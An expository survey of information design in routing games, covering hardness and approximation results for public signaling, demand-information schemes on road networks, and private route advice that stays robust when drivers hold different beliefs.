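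If the planner gains only when every commuter takes the train, one large error spoils the result, so α has to be about n times smaller. The number of draws grows only with the logarithm of n, so about 3,400 are enough for a million commuters.

After fixing the number of draws, s, the planner lists the permitted beliefs, works out the payoff at each, and solves a linear program for the probabilities that make the beliefs average to the prior. With 600 draws there are 601 permitted beliefs for two states, 180,901 for three, and about 3 × 10¹⁹ for ten. For a fixed number of draws the running time is polynomial in the number of states, but the exponent is so large that the method is mainly of theoretical interest.

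Stability and the Lipschitz property are both necessary for a general result of this kind. With stability alone, approximating the best belief is hard unless P = NP, even for a payoff that satisfies a weaker Lipschitz condition. With the Lipschitz property alone, the problem is hard if a conjecture about hidden cliques in random graphs is true. Even with both properties, there is no FPTAS in general.

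### General games

In a normal-form game, the input lists every player's payoff for every combination of actions. A change of belief can destroy an equilibrium, but if every expected payoff changes by at most δ, the old strategies are still an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than 2δ by deviating.

Sampling must approximately preserve all the payoffs that matter to the players at once, so the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. The running time is therefore quasi-polynomial, roughly n^(log n) for an input of size n, which is more than any polynomial but far less than an exponential. For a fixed number of players, the resulting scheme is within ε of the best one if players accept strategies they could improve on by at most ε.

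*Signaling in Quasipolynomial time* (2014) obtained a guarantee of this kind by listing strategies instead of beliefs. With m actions, it considers only mixed strategies that choose uniformly from a list of about (log m)/ε² actions. The beliefs at which a given combination of strategies is an approximate equilibrium form a polytope, so one linear program finds the best way to split the prior among these polytopes. The program for road networks has the same structure, with supports in place of strategies.

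Few road networks are small enough for these methods. Even with two drivers, a billion routes each would require a table of 10¹⁸ entries, and the running time grows rapidly with the number of players. Accepting approximate equilibria is less of a problem in traffic, since few drivers would change route to save several seconds.

### Limits from zero-sum games

Bhaskar and colleagues show that these guarantees are hard to improve, even in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Every equilibrium of such a game gives the first player the same payoff, called the value of the game. Their planner chooses public signals to maximize the average value. In an ε-equilibrium, the first player's payoff differs from the value by at most ε, so approximate equilibria change the planner's objective by at most ε.

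The optimal signaling problem has no FPTAS with an additive error unless P = NP. The proof uses the dual program, which sets a price for each state. The dual's separation problem is to find the belief that maximizes the value of the game minus the expected price, and even an FPTAS for this is NP-hard. An FPTAS for signaling would yield one for the separation problem. Zhou and colleagues lacked such a reduction for their conjecture on correlated equilibria. The reduction works here because the prior is the objective of the dual, and a signaling algorithm has to work for every prior.

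Because a quasi-polynomial method exists, a proof that a PTAS is NP-hard would imply that every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which would be surprising. Bhaskar and colleagues instead rely on the planted clique problem. In this problem, each pair of nodes in an n-node graph is connected with probability 1/2, then k chosen nodes are all connected to each other, and an algorithm must find those k nodes. Searching through small sets of nodes takes quasi-polynomial time. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds if k is much smaller than √n.

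Dughmi introduced a game that illustrates the connection. The state is a node of a graph, and an attacker and a defender each choose a node. The attacker gains 1 for choosing a neighbour of the state, loses 5 if the defender chooses the state, and loses another 5 if the defender chooses the attacker's node.

If the planner reveals the state, the defender chooses it and the attacker's payoff is −4. If the planner reveals nothing, the attacker gets about 1/2 on a large random graph. The planner can do better by announcing a clique of 100 nodes that contains the state. The attacker chooses one of them at random and gets 0.99 from being next to the state. The expected penalty is at most 0.1 whichever node the defender chooses, so the attacker gets at least 0.89.

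To use this policy for every state, the planner needs many cliques that together cover most of the graph, so an algorithm that finds a good scheme also finds hidden cliques. The penalties in Dughmi's game have to grow with the graph, so his argument rules out only an FPTAS. Bhaskar and colleagues use a different game with bounded payoffs and prove that no PTAS exists if the planted clique conjecture is true. They also give a PTAS for zero-sum games whose payoffs satisfy a Lipschitz condition, although these games are not stable in the sense of Cheng and colleagues.

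### The assumptions in late 2026

Rubinstein had independently ruled out an additive PTAS for zero-sum signaling, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof by its models that the hypothesis is false (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The proof has a public formalization in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and does not imply P = NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*).

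If the exponential time hypothesis is false, Rubinstein's theorem no longer rules out a PTAS. His argument may still be evidence against one, because reductions of this kind usually show that a PTAS would solve 3SAT in time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of variables, and refuting the hypothesis doesn't by itself provide an algorithm that fast. Bhaskar and colleagues had also used the hypothesis to argue that quasi-polynomial time is the best possible for finding a single best belief without stability, and that conclusion would no longer follow either.

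Their main theorems do not depend on it. As of September 2026, no polynomial-time algorithm was known for planted cliques much smaller than √n, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026). The evidence for the conjecture includes proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail, but another kind might succeed. The case against a PTAS is therefore weaker than the case against an FPTAS, which assumes only P ≠ NP.

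The 4/3 barrier for road networks also depends on P ≠ NP, which was still unproved when Basu and Sabin (2026) surveyed the field on 28 November in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that week that a proof "is not far".

### Light and heavy traffic

Griesbach and colleagues find a good approximation for a road network with only two states, a case that none of these limits rules out. The planner knows how much traffic there will be, while drivers know only the probabilities. All drivers have the same origin and destination, and costs are affine and known to everyone.

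The model sets the largest possible demand to 1. In state θ, each driver travels with probability d(θ), independently of the others, so the demand is d(θ). Drivers choose a route before they know whether they will travel, and pay nothing if they stay at home. If a share xₑ of them has chosen a route through edge e, the expected cost of that edge is

aₑ·xₑ·M₂ + bₑ·M₁, where M₁ = Σ_θ μ(θ)·d(θ) and M₂ = Σ_θ μ(θ)·d(θ)².

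The equilibrium is the same whether drivers choose before or after learning that they will travel. A driver who knows she will travel gives more weight to heavy traffic, because she is more likely to be on the road on a day when traffic is heavy.

Their example has two parallel roads. One takes time x when it carries traffic x, and the other always takes 5/6. Demand is 1/2 or 1, with equal probability. A driver who is travelling believes that demand is high with probability 2/3. If everybody takes the first road, she expects a trip of (1/3)(1/2) + (2/3)(1) = 5/6, which is no worse than the second. So without a signal everybody takes the first road, and the social cost is 1/4 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, or 5/8 on average.

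Under full revelation, nothing changes on quiet days. On busy days, a sixth of the traffic moves to the second road, every trip takes 5/6, and the social cost falls from 1 to 5/6. The average social cost is 13/24, about 13% less than without a signal.

When μ is the probability of high demand, the equilibrium cost in this example is (1 + 3μ)/4 for μ ≤ 1/2 and 5(1 + μ)/12 for μ > 1/2. This cost is concave in μ, so full revelation is the best public scheme at every prior. The cost also increases with μ, a property the algorithm for general networks depends on.

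### Why the cost rises with the probability of heavy traffic

Dividing every edge's expected cost by M₁ doesn't change which routes are cheapest. The cost of edge e becomes aₑ·zₑ + bₑ, with zₑ = xₑ·M₂/M₁. Drivers therefore spread themselves over the network exactly as if they knew that demand was M₂/M₁, which is the demand a travelling driver expects. If L(D) is the length of a trip when everyone knows that demand is D, the equilibrium cost is

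C(μ) = M₁·L(M₂/M₁).

With two levels of demand, M₁ and M₂/M₁ both increase when high demand becomes more likely. L never falls as demand rises, even on networks with Braess's paradox. To see this, let V(D) be the lowest value of the potential when D units of traffic cross the network. V is convex because the potential is convex and averaging two traffic patterns gives a feasible pattern for the average demand. An extra unit of traffic raises V by the cost of a lowest-cost route, so L is the slope of V and never falls. Hence C(μ) never falls either.

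L is piecewise linear, with one piece for each support. On a piece where L(D) = αD + γ, the formula gives C = α·M₂ + γ·M₁, which is linear in μ. The cost curve is therefore piecewise linear, as in the model with uncertain travel times.

Full revelation can be suboptimal even when expected total travel time rises with the probability μ of high demand. Griesbach and colleagues give an example on Braess's network, with a travel time of 1/20 on the shortcut and 1/2 on each of the two constant edges. Demand is 2/5 or 1. Expected total travel time is 0.34 at μ = 0, 0.40 at μ = 2/57, where drivers begin to use the outer routes, 0.76 at μ = 2/3, where they stop using the shortcut, and 1 at μ = 1. At μ = 2/3, full revelation gives 0.78, which is worse than the 0.76 from revealing nothing.

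When the prior probability of high demand is 1/2, the expected cost is 0.67 under full revelation, 0.665 under silence, and 0.655 under the best scheme. That scheme sends a "busy" signal on every busy day and on half of the quiet ones, which raises the belief in high demand to 2/3, just enough to keep everybody off the shortcut.

### Sampling beliefs around the prior

With two states, the task is to find the two points on the cost curve whose joining line is lowest at the prior μ₀. An algorithm could try pairs of evenly spaced beliefs, but the best ones may be extremely close to the prior. Griesbach and colleagues therefore sample at distances that shrink by a constant factor. With δ = ε/3, the samples are

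μ₀ − μ₀/(1 + δ)^j and μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)/(1 + δ)^k, for j, k = 0, 1, 2, …

The algorithm samples beliefs from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, with more samples near the prior μ₀. It computes the equilibrium cost at each sample and finds the pair of points whose connecting line is lowest at μ₀. It then compares the line's height at μ₀ with C(μ₀), the cost of revealing no information, and uses the policy with the lower cost.

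Suppose the best scheme uses beliefs at a distance u below the prior and v above it. The error has two sources.

- For each of the two beliefs, choose the nearest sample at or below it. Costs never fall as μ rises, so the equilibrium costs at both samples are no higher than at the beliefs they replace.
- The lower sample may be farther from the prior, at a distance of up to (1 + δ)u, and the upper one nearer, at a distance of at least v/(1 + δ). Because the beliefs must average to the prior, the more expensive upper signal may have to go out more often. This raises the expected cost by a factor of at most (1 + δ)², which is less than 1 + ε.

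Monotonicity matters in both steps. It ensures that moving to a lower belief is safe, and that the upper signal is the expensive one.

In the Braess example with δ = 0.1, the algorithm pairs the belief 0 with a sample at about 0.659, close to the ideal 2/3. The resulting cost is 0.6553, or 0.05% above the optimum, although the guarantee allows an error of up to 21%.

The algorithm is an FPTAS because the number of samples is polynomial in the size of the network, the number of digits in the input and 1/ε. Some optimal scheme uses only beliefs where the curve changes slope and the certain beliefs at its ends. The beliefs where the slope changes solve linear equations with coefficients from the input, so there is a limit to how close they can be to the prior without coinciding with it. That distance can be exponentially small, but geometrically spaced samples reach it quickly. With ε = 0.1,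 about 630 samples on each side of the prior get within a billionth of the initial distance from it, whereas it would take a billion evenly spaced samples.

It covers only two levels of demand. With three or more, beliefs no longer lie on a line, and moving the probabilities can raise M₁ while lowering M₂/M₁, or the reverse. Given a list of supports, the linear program of Griesbach and colleagues still solves the problem exactly for any number of levels, but nested Braess networks can make that list exponentially long here too.

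The proof also fails when travel times are uncertain, because the cost curve may rise in one place and fall steeply in another. If the state changes only the constant terms bₑ, a planner who accepts an absolute error can use evenly spaced beliefs instead. Raising bₑ by a small amount changes the equilibrium trip time by at most that amount. With two states, let B be the sum over all edges of the difference in bₑ between them. Dividing the beliefs into N equal intervals then gives a scheme within B/(2N) of the best. If the differences add up to 30 minutes, 100 intervals limit the error to nine seconds. The method becomes slow only if the possible delays are vastly longer than a normal trip.

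### Six road networks

To see how much information about demand would help in practice, Griesbach and colleagues used public data for six road networks. They chose 40 random origin-destination pairs in each network and sent all the network's traffic between them. The low demand was 20% of the high demand, each had probability 1/2, and travel times followed the linear version of the Bureau of Public Roads formula. They computed the best schemes from complete lists of supports.

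| Network | Links | Supports, average (maximum) | Silence above best scheme | Best scheme above optimal routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 76 | 4.67 (9) | 0.64% | 1.35% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 258 | 5.15 (12) | 0.52% | 1.01% |
| Berlin-Friedrichshain | 523 | 5.28 (12) | 0.49% | 1.06% |
| Berlin, Prenzlauer Berg | 749 | 4.90 (11) | 0.42% | 0.91% |
| Berlin-Tiergarten | 766 | 5.10 (11) | 0.51% | 1.17% |
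| Berlin-Mitte | 871 | 5.15 (11) | 0.45% | 1.08% |

The number of supports hardly grew with network size, so the exact method was fast enough to make the FPTAS unnecessary. Full revelation was optimal in every instance on five of the six networks and in 98% of instances on the sixth, Berlin-Friedrichshain. In the plotted exception, the planner always sends the same signal on quiet days and mixes two signals on busy ones. On some networks, the cost curve was neither concave nor linear in roughly one instance in five, but full revelation can be optimal at a particular prior without either property.

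The savings were small because, even without signals, selfish routing produced a total travel time only 1.3% to 2% above the optimum. The best information policy removed about a third of that excess. With affine delays, the excess can be as high as 33%. As in the earlier Sioux Falls experiment, however, there was only one stream of traffic at a time, and delays grew linearly with traffic.

### Searching without a global guarantee

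In February 2026, Masiha and colleagues published a method for much more general problems, but they do not compare its solutions with the best policy. The leader chooses parameters w, such as tolls or capacities, that change the costs of a congestion game. The followers then reach a Wardrop equilibrium, and the leader tries to minimize its social cost F(w).

Followers in this model may choose routes or more complex objects, such as tours through a fixed set of nodes. To compute an equilibrium without listing all the options, the algorithm uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which at each step needs only the option with the lowest current cost. Finding that option is an ordinary shortest-path problem for routes but is NP-hard for tours, so the algorithm first compiles all feasible tours into a compressed diagram in which tours share common parts. The lowest-cost tour is then the lowest-cost path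 through the diagram. In the largest experiment, a diagram with about a million nodes represents 3.8 × 10¹⁴ tours.

When even the diagram is too large to search at every step, the algorithm samples tours from it and uses the one with the lowest cost. The error after T steps is proportional to 1/(κT), where κ is the probability that the sample contains a lowest-cost tour. If there is only one such tour, a uniform sample of 1,000 from 3.8 × 10¹⁴ tours almost never contains it. Since every edge adds to the cost, low-cost tours tend to be short, so the algorithm can improve its chances by drawing a length first and then a tour of that length.

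To improve w, the algorithm needs the direction in which F falls, but F has kinks wherever the set of used options changes. It therefore estimates slopes from values of F alone, which is what "zeroth-order" means. It picks a random direction u of length 1, computes the equilibrium at w + ru and w − ru for a small distance r, and uses

k·[F(w + ru) − F(w − ru)]/(2r)·u

as an estimate of the slope, where k is the number of parameters. It averages several such estimates, moves w the opposite way, and returns it to the permitted range if necessary.

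A one-parameter example shows how the estimate behaves at a kink. Suppose one road takes time x, where x is the share of drivers using it, and the other always takes w. When w ≤ 1, a share w of the drivers uses the first road and every trip takes w. When w > 1, everybody uses the first road and every trip takes 1. At the kink, w = 1, the estimate with r = 0.1 is (1 − 0.9)/0.2 = 0.5, halfway between the slopes of 1 below the kink and 0 above it.

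Masiha and colleagues prove that the search reaches a point where some average of the nearby slopes is close to zero. That point could be a local minimum, but it could also be a plateau or a local maximum. Their upper bound on the number of searches for a lowest-cost option grows with the sixth power of the accuracy, so halving the remaining slope multiplies the bound by 64. The method gives no lower bound on the best possible cost, whereas semidefinite relaxations can give one for some problems with private route advice.

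In the experiments, the leader distributes a fixed amount of extra capacity over the edges. The three networks, built from data for Winnipeg, Chicago and Philadelphia, have 82 to 176 edges. The baseline is a 2021 method by Sakaue and Nakamura that smooths the equilibrium computation and differentiates through every step of it.

- With 31 million ordinary routes, the new method reached a similar social cost, ran about 23 times faster per update of w, and used 0.28 GiB of memory instead of 10.2.
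- With 2.5 million routes that visit every node once, it was about 61 times faster with the exact diagram. Sampling was hardly any faster there, and its equilibria were less accurate.
- With 3.8 × 10¹⁴ tours, the older method used 194 GiB and finished no more than five updates in ten hours. The exact diagram took about 37 seconds per update, and samples of 1,000 chosen by length were six to seven times faster with similar accuracy. Uniform sampling made almost no progress.

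These experiments show that large equilibrium problems can be solved within a search, but not how far the final capacities are from optimal, because no method in the comparison can compute the optimum.

### From capacities to signals

A planner who commits to an information policy could use the same equilibrium solver, because expected costs still rise with traffic. The algorithm would adjust the probability of each signal in each state, keeping the probabilities nonnegative and making them add up to 1 in every state. Evaluating a policy would require computing one equilibrium per signal instead of one in total. With five states and five signals, the algorithm would have 25 probabilities to adjust and five equilibria to compute for each evaluation.

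However, a local search over schemes can get stuck at one that reveals nothing. If every signal leaves drivers with the prior, a small change makes one signal slightly more optimistic and another slightly more pessimistic, and the effects cancel to first order unless the cost curve has a kink at the prior. In the earlier example with three parallel links, the trip takes 3 at every belief between 1/4 and 4/5. From a prior of 1/2, small changes to a scheme that reveals nothing therefore have no effect, and the search would stop there even though full revelation would cut the trip to 2.

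A safer method would be to search for beliefs and let a linear program choose the probabilities. The planner starts with the beliefs that put probability 1 on a single state and uses the linear program to split the prior among them. A numerical search then looks for a belief at which the equilibrium cost is below the expected price from the dual program. The planner adds this belief to the list and solves the linear program again. This is column generation with a local search in place of an exact oracle.

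The list starts with the beliefs that are certain of one state, so the result is never worse than full revelation. With affine costs, it is therefore within a factor of 4/3 of the best public scheme. The search may miss a belief that would improve the result, and the hardness theorem of Bhaskar and colleagues implies that no polynomial-time version can guarantee a smaller factor on every network unless P = NP.

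## Private route advice and followers who depart from the model, 2019–2026

The approximation methods described so far send every driver the same signal. An app can also advise each driver separately, and in the example with two links and two states this lowered the social cost to that of optimal routing. *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (Zhu and Savla, 2020) proves that in the continuum model private advice can always do at least as well as a public signal, since the planner can tell each driver to take a route she might have chosen after hearing that signal. The best private advice is harder to compute, however, because the obedience program for finitely many drivers needs a variable for every list of recommendations, and a continuum of drivers has no such lists.

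### Advice for a continuum of drivers

Take n parallel roads and one unit of traffic. In state θ the planner draws a traffic pattern x = (x₁, …, xₙ) with probability φ(x | θ) and tells a random share xᵢ of the drivers to take road i. A driver who hears "take road i" gives more weight to patterns that send many drivers there, and she obeys if, for every other road j,

Σ_θ μ₀(θ) Σ_x φ(x | θ)·xᵢ·[cᵢ,θ(xᵢ) − cⱼ,θ(xⱼ)] ≤ 0.

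If the planner had a fixed, finite set of patterns, this condition would be linear in the probabilities, and a linear program would find the best scheme. But the planner can choose from infinitely many patterns. If the planner treats the loads as unknowns instead, the condition contains products of loads and is generally not convex, so two patterns can satisfy it while their average violates it.

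For example, suppose that there is only one state, that road 1 takes x₁ + 1/2 and that road 2 takes x₂. Drivers on road 1 do not prefer road 2 if

x₁·(x₁ + 1/2 − x₂) ≤ 0.

The condition that no driver on road 1 would rather take road 2 holds when all the traffic is on a third road, because nobody is on road 1. It also holds when a quarter of the traffic takes road 1 and the rest takes road 2, since the travel time on both roads is then 3/4. The average of these two patterns puts 1/8 of the traffic on road 1 and 3/8 on road 2. The travel time is then 5/8 on road 1 and 3/8 on road 2, so the drivers on road 1 would rather switch to road 2.

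With only two roads and affine costs, this problem disappears. Since x₂ = 1 − x₁, the term for road 1 in each state becomes

(a₁ + a₂)x₁² + (b₁ − b₂ − a₂)x₁,

which is convex, and the same is true for road 2. If a scheme draws among several patterns in some state, the planner can replace them with their average. By convexity, neither the social cost nor the left side of an obedience condition rises. Zhu and Savla thus find that an optimal scheme needs only one pattern per state, so that all the randomness lies in which drivers hear which recommendation.

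### Finitely many patterns and a lower bound

For more roads, Zhu and Savla use the fact that the patterns matter only through certain averages, called moments. With affine costs, the social cost and the obedience conditions contain only the terms xᵢ, xᵢ² and xᵢxⱼ, so two schemes that give these terms the same averages in every state are equally good. If costs are polynomials of degree D, only the moments up to order D + 1 matter, and a theorem by Tchakaloff implies that finitely many patterns, drawn with suitable probabilities, can reproduce them.

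With s states, n roads and travel times that are polynomials of degree D in traffic, s times the binomial coefficient "D + n choose D + 1" patterns are always enough. For two roads, two states and travel times that grow with the fourth power of traffic, this gives 12 patterns. In an example of this kind, Zhu and Savla found that schemes with two patterns did as well as schemes with three or four. With ten roads instead of two, the bound is 4,004. On general networks n is the number of routes, so the bound is too high to be useful for large networks.

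Even with few patterns, the problem is not convex, and a numerical search can stop at a poor scheme. Zhu and Savla therefore also compute a lower bound on the cost of every scheme. If the average of x₁ is m₁ and the average of x₁² is m₂, then m₂ ≥ m₁², because a variance is never negative. More generally, the average of the square of any polynomial in the loads is at least zero, which means a certain matrix of moments has no negative eigenvalue. Minimising a linear function under such a condition is a semidefinite program, which generalises a linear program and which standard software can solve.

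The semidefinite program's solution may satisfy the condition without corresponding to any actual scheme, so its value is at most the true optimum. Adding conditions on higher moments rules out more of these false solutions, giving a sequence of successively tighter bounds. With two roads, the simplest program is already exact when all drivers use the service. In Zhu and Savla's other small examples, a search from 100 starting points found schemes whose cost differed negligibly from the bound given by the third program in the sequence.

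A planner can thus know that a scheme is nearly optimal. However, in tests with up to five parallel roads, the computing time needed appeared to grow exponentially with the number of roads.

### When only some drivers use the service

Zhu and Savla's model also allows a share of the drivers to receive no advice. These drivers know the planner's scheme but choose a route without a message, so they spread over the roads in the same way in every state.

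In one of their examples, five units of traffic choose between two roads. State 1 has probability 0.6. Road 1 then takes 5 + 4x, where x is the traffic on it, and road 2 takes 25 + 2x. In state 2, road 1 takes 20 + x and road 2 takes 15 + 2x. The expected total travel time depends on how many drivers the service reaches and what it tells them:

| Drivers reached | Full information | Best private advice |
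|---|---|---|
| None | 113.3 | 113.3 |
| A quarter | 112.9 | 111.3 |
| Half | 115.2 | 109.6 |
| All | 118.3 | 109.6 |

With optimal routing the total would be 107.5. (Zhu and Savla print 83.33, which does not fit their parameters.)

Giving full information to a quarter of drivers slightly reduces total travel time. If everyone gets it, all five units of traffic take road 1 in state 1, and the total is higher than if nobody had any information. The best private advice sends about 0.9 units to road 2 in state 1 and 2.1 units in state 2. The service needs only enough users to supply road 2's traffic in state 2, about 43% of all drivers, and adding more doesn't reduce the total further.

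Zhu and Savla prove that the cost of the best private scheme with one pattern per state never rises as more drivers join the service. Suppose the service grows from half of the drivers to three quarters. It can advise its old users as before and send the newcomers, at random and in the same proportions, down the routes they were already taking. The traffic doesn't change in any state. A driver who hears "take road i" is either an old user, for whom road i was the best choice given the old advice, or a newcomer, for whom it was the best choice without advice. She doesn't know which she is, but she would obey in either case, so she also obeys without knowing. The argument also works for schemes that randomise over patterns.

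A planner who uses a public signal cannot give newcomers a different message from everyone else. A road authority that posts information on a motorway sign therefore has to worry about how many people read it, whereas an app that designs its recommendations for half of the drivers can adjust them as more drivers join.

### When advice works as well as control

Vasserman and colleagues measured how far obedient advice can fall short of optimal routing in the worst case. Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como (2023), in *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, study when obedient advice achieves optimal routing, using private signals and affine costs. For two parallel roads, they give a condition on the mean and variance of the difference between the roads. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, derive the same condition from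 a theorem about more general networks.

The condition is easy to derive. Let the state change only the constants b₁ and b₂, and suppose that optimal routing uses both roads in every state. At the optimum, moving a little traffic from one road to the other does not change the total, so

2a₁x₁ + b₁ = 2a₂x₂ + b₂.

It follows that the difference in travel time between the roads, c₁ − c₂, is exactly half the difference between the empty roads, (b₁ − b₂)/2. Write d for b₁ − b₂. Since the loads add up to 1, the optimal load on road 1 is (2a₂ − d)/(2(a₁ + a₂)). A driver who hears "take road 1" therefore obeys if the average of d·(2a₂ − d) is at most zero. If d has mean Δ and variance σ², this means

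σ² ≥ Δ·(2a₂ − Δ),

and the corresponding condition for road 2 is σ² ≥ −Δ·(2a₁ + Δ).

If the roads are equally fast on average, Δ is zero and both conditions hold, so private advice always achieves the optimum. If road 1 is slower on average, a driver will accept a recommendation to take it only if the variance is large enough for her to believe that it may be much faster than road 2 that day.

In an example from Ambrogio and colleagues, road 1 takes 2 + x₁. Road 2 takes 9/5 + z + x₂ on bad days and 9/5 − z + x₂ on good days, which are equally likely. The number z, between 0 and 4/5, measures how much road 2 varies. The average trip takes 2.4 whether the planner reveals everything or nothing, but would take 2.395 − z²/8 with optimal routing. Since Δ is 0.2, the condition requires z² ≥ 0.36, so private advice achieves the optimum when z is at least 0.6.

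At z = 0.6, the planner sends 60% of the drivers over road 1 on bad days and 30% on good days. A driver who hears "take road 1" believes the day is bad with probability 2/3. She expects the trip to take (2/3)·2.6 + (1/3)·2.3 = 2.5 on road 1 and (2/3)·2.8 + (1/3)·1.9 = 2.5 on road 2, so she is just willing to obey. The average trip takes 2.35, about 2% less than without advice. At z = 0.8, the saving is 3.5%. Advice saves more time when the road is less predictable, because drivers then know less and the planner's information is more useful.

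With three or more roads, equal averages no longer guarantee that private advice can achieve the optimum. Suppose that three roads have the same slope and that their empty travel times are c + h, c + 1.5h and c, where h is a random number with mean zero. Optimal routing puts slightly more traffic on road 1 when h is negative. A driver who is told to take road 1 therefore suspects that h is negative, in which case road 2 is even faster, so she switches, and private advice cannot achieve the optimum. Ambrogio and colleagues prove that private advice can achieve it on any number of parallel roads if the averages are equal, the roads' delays are uncorrelated, and optimal routing uses every road.

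On networks with shared links, drivers may not follow the planner's optimal recommendations. A blockage on one route can make it optimal to send less traffic down another, for example if the two routes share few links but both compete with a third. A driver told to take the second route then has reason to think the first is clear, and switches to it. Ambrogio and colleagues give a network with seven links and four routes on which this happens, although only one link is uncertain and all four routes are equally fast on average when empty.

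Their theorem applies when the loads on the roads determine how many drivers take each route, which is not the case for two pairs of parallel roads in sequence. If each road carries half of the traffic, the drivers on the upper road of the first pair could all take the upper road of the second, all take the lower one, or divide in any other way. Each division gives drivers different information, and the planner would have to find one that they obey.

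The theorem also covers only schemes that fix the share of drivers on each route once the state is known. When link loads determine route loads, this restriction cannot prevent the planner from reaching the optimum, because the optimum itself requires fixed shares in each state. The restriction may still matter when the planner cannot reach the optimum, since drawing the shares at random might then do better. Private advice is thus optimal on some networks but not others, and even on two roads, whether it is optimal depends on the prior.

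### Drivers who start from different beliefs

In the last example, the driver who hears "take road 1" is indifferent between roads 1 and 2. If she thought beforehand that bad days were even slightly rarer than the planner assumes, she would take road 2 instead. Optimal schemes often leave drivers indifferent because the planner uses up all the slack in the obedience conditions.

Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, study recommendation schemes for parallel roads that drivers will obey even when their priors differ from the planner's prior, μ₀. They require obedience under every prior within a distance ε of μ₀, so drivers with priors in that range obey even if no two of them share the same prior.

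The test is simple to write down because obedience is linear in the prior. For a pair of roads i and j, let D(θ) be the contribution of state θ to the driver's gain from obeying,

D(θ) = Σ_x φ(x | θ)·xᵢ·[cⱼ,θ(xⱼ) − cᵢ,θ(xᵢ)].

Ordinary obedience requires Σ_θ μ₀(θ)·D(θ) ≥ 0. If ε is small enough that every point within that distance is a valid belief, robust obedience requires

Σ_θ μ₀(θ)·D(θ) − ε·‖D − D̄‖ ≥ 0,

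where D̄ is the average of D over the states and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The more a driver's gain from obeying varies between states, the more a wrong belief matters. With a fixed menu of patterns, the planner can find the best robust scheme by convex optimisation.

In the example with two links and two states, the private scheme is quite robust to drivers whose priors differ from the planner's. When a driver hears "take link 1", state 1 contributes −1/4 to her incentive to obey and state 2 contributes 1. She therefore obeys as long as her prior gives state 2 a probability of at least 1/5, well below the planner's prior of 1/2.

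In the example with good and bad days, the margin at z = 0.6 is zero, but the planner can create one. If the scheme has to work for everyone who gives bad days a probability between 40% and 60%, the planner sends about 58% of the drivers over road 1 on bad days and 27% on good days, and the average trip lengthens only from 2.35 to about 2.351.

Hu and Ferguson prove that the best cost never falls as ε grows, and that a robust scheme always exists if the planner may recommend any traffic pattern. The planner can recommend the equilibrium of the current state, in which each driver's road is the fastest available to her. She then has no reason to deviate, whatever she believes about the state. These recommendations produce the same traffic as full revelation, so with affine costs the 4/3 guarantee holds under any prior.

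Robust schemes may not exist if the planner can use only some traffic patterns, perhaps because a city wants to keep traffic off residential streets. In Hu and Ferguson's example, the only permitted pattern sends everyone over road 1. In state 1, the travel time is 0 on road 1 and 2 on road 2; in state 2, it is 2 on road 1 and 1 on road 2. Drivers obey if they give state 1 a probability of at least 1/3. If the prior is exactly 1/3, the scheme is obedient for ε = 0 but not for any larger ε, and no other scheme is available.

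Hu and Ferguson also give a formula for a scheme's guaranteed margin. It applies only when every road the planner recommends is strictly faster than all the others at that moment. Drivers would then obey under any prior, so the true margin has no limit and the formula understates it. The robust condition with D̄ is the useful one, and they use it to simulate 100 random games with five roads, five states and a menu of six patterns. Among the games with an obedient scheme, the extra cost of robustness rose and varied more between games as ε increased, and in some games no scheme was robust beyond a certain ε.

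### Finding out what drivers believe

A planner could also infer the drivers' prior from the traffic that forms after public signals. *Inferring the prior in routing games using public signalling* (Verbree and Cherukuri, 2021) shows that, under mild conditions, some signalling scheme reveals the prior exactly. It also gives an algorithm that finds such a scheme in a finite number of steps. The scheme still works after a small enough perturbation.

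In the two-link example, where μ is the believed probability of state 2, link 1 gets a share 2μ of the traffic for μ up to 1/2 and all of it above that. If the planner sends no signal and everyone takes link 1, the planner learns only that the prior probability of state 2 is at least 1/2.

Suppose the planner always sends signal A in state 1, and sends it a quarter of the time in state 2. Signal A then divides the odds of state 2 by four. If 40% of the traffic takes link 1 after A, drivers must assign state 2 a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Their prior odds were therefore even, a probability of 1/2. If everyone had still taken link 1 after A, the planner could have tried again with a probability smaller than a quarter.

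This works only if drivers know each new scheme and believe in it, so the planner would have to announce its experiments. Verbree and Cherukuri give conditions under which the planner can identify the size of each group when groups hold different priors. A planner that knows these sizes could design a scheme for the groups that exist instead of guarding against every prior within ε.

### Drivers who settle for nearly the fastest route

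All these conditions assume that drivers switch routes to save any amount of time, however small. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, assume instead that each driver accepts any route that takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest one. They compare the total travel time under these route choices with that of an exact equilibrium.

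One example chains ten copies of Pigou's network together, so at equilibrium everyone takes the congestible road in every section and each trip takes 10. Suppose a navigation app divides the drivers into ten equal groups and sends each group over the constant road, which always takes 1, in a different section. The congestible roads then carry 90% of the traffic and take 0.9 each, so every trip takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1. The fastest route would take 9, so drivers lose only about 1% by following the app, while their trips are 9% shorter than at equilibrium. The app needs no information about the state of the roads to do this.

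No other network with affine costs allows a larger saving at that level of tolerance. To see why, let K be the total travel time at equilibrium. Let T be the amount by which that total would fall if the drivers kept their routes but the roads had the travel times of the new pattern. Let R be the extra time that the new pattern takes at those same travel times. The saving is then T − R. For affine costs, Cheng and Jiang show that R is at least T²/K. The drivers' tolerance implies that R is at most ε(K − T). With t = T/K, these bounds give

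t² ≤ ε(1 − t), and a relative saving of at most t − t².

In the example ε is 1/90, so t is at most 1/10 and the saving is at most 9%.

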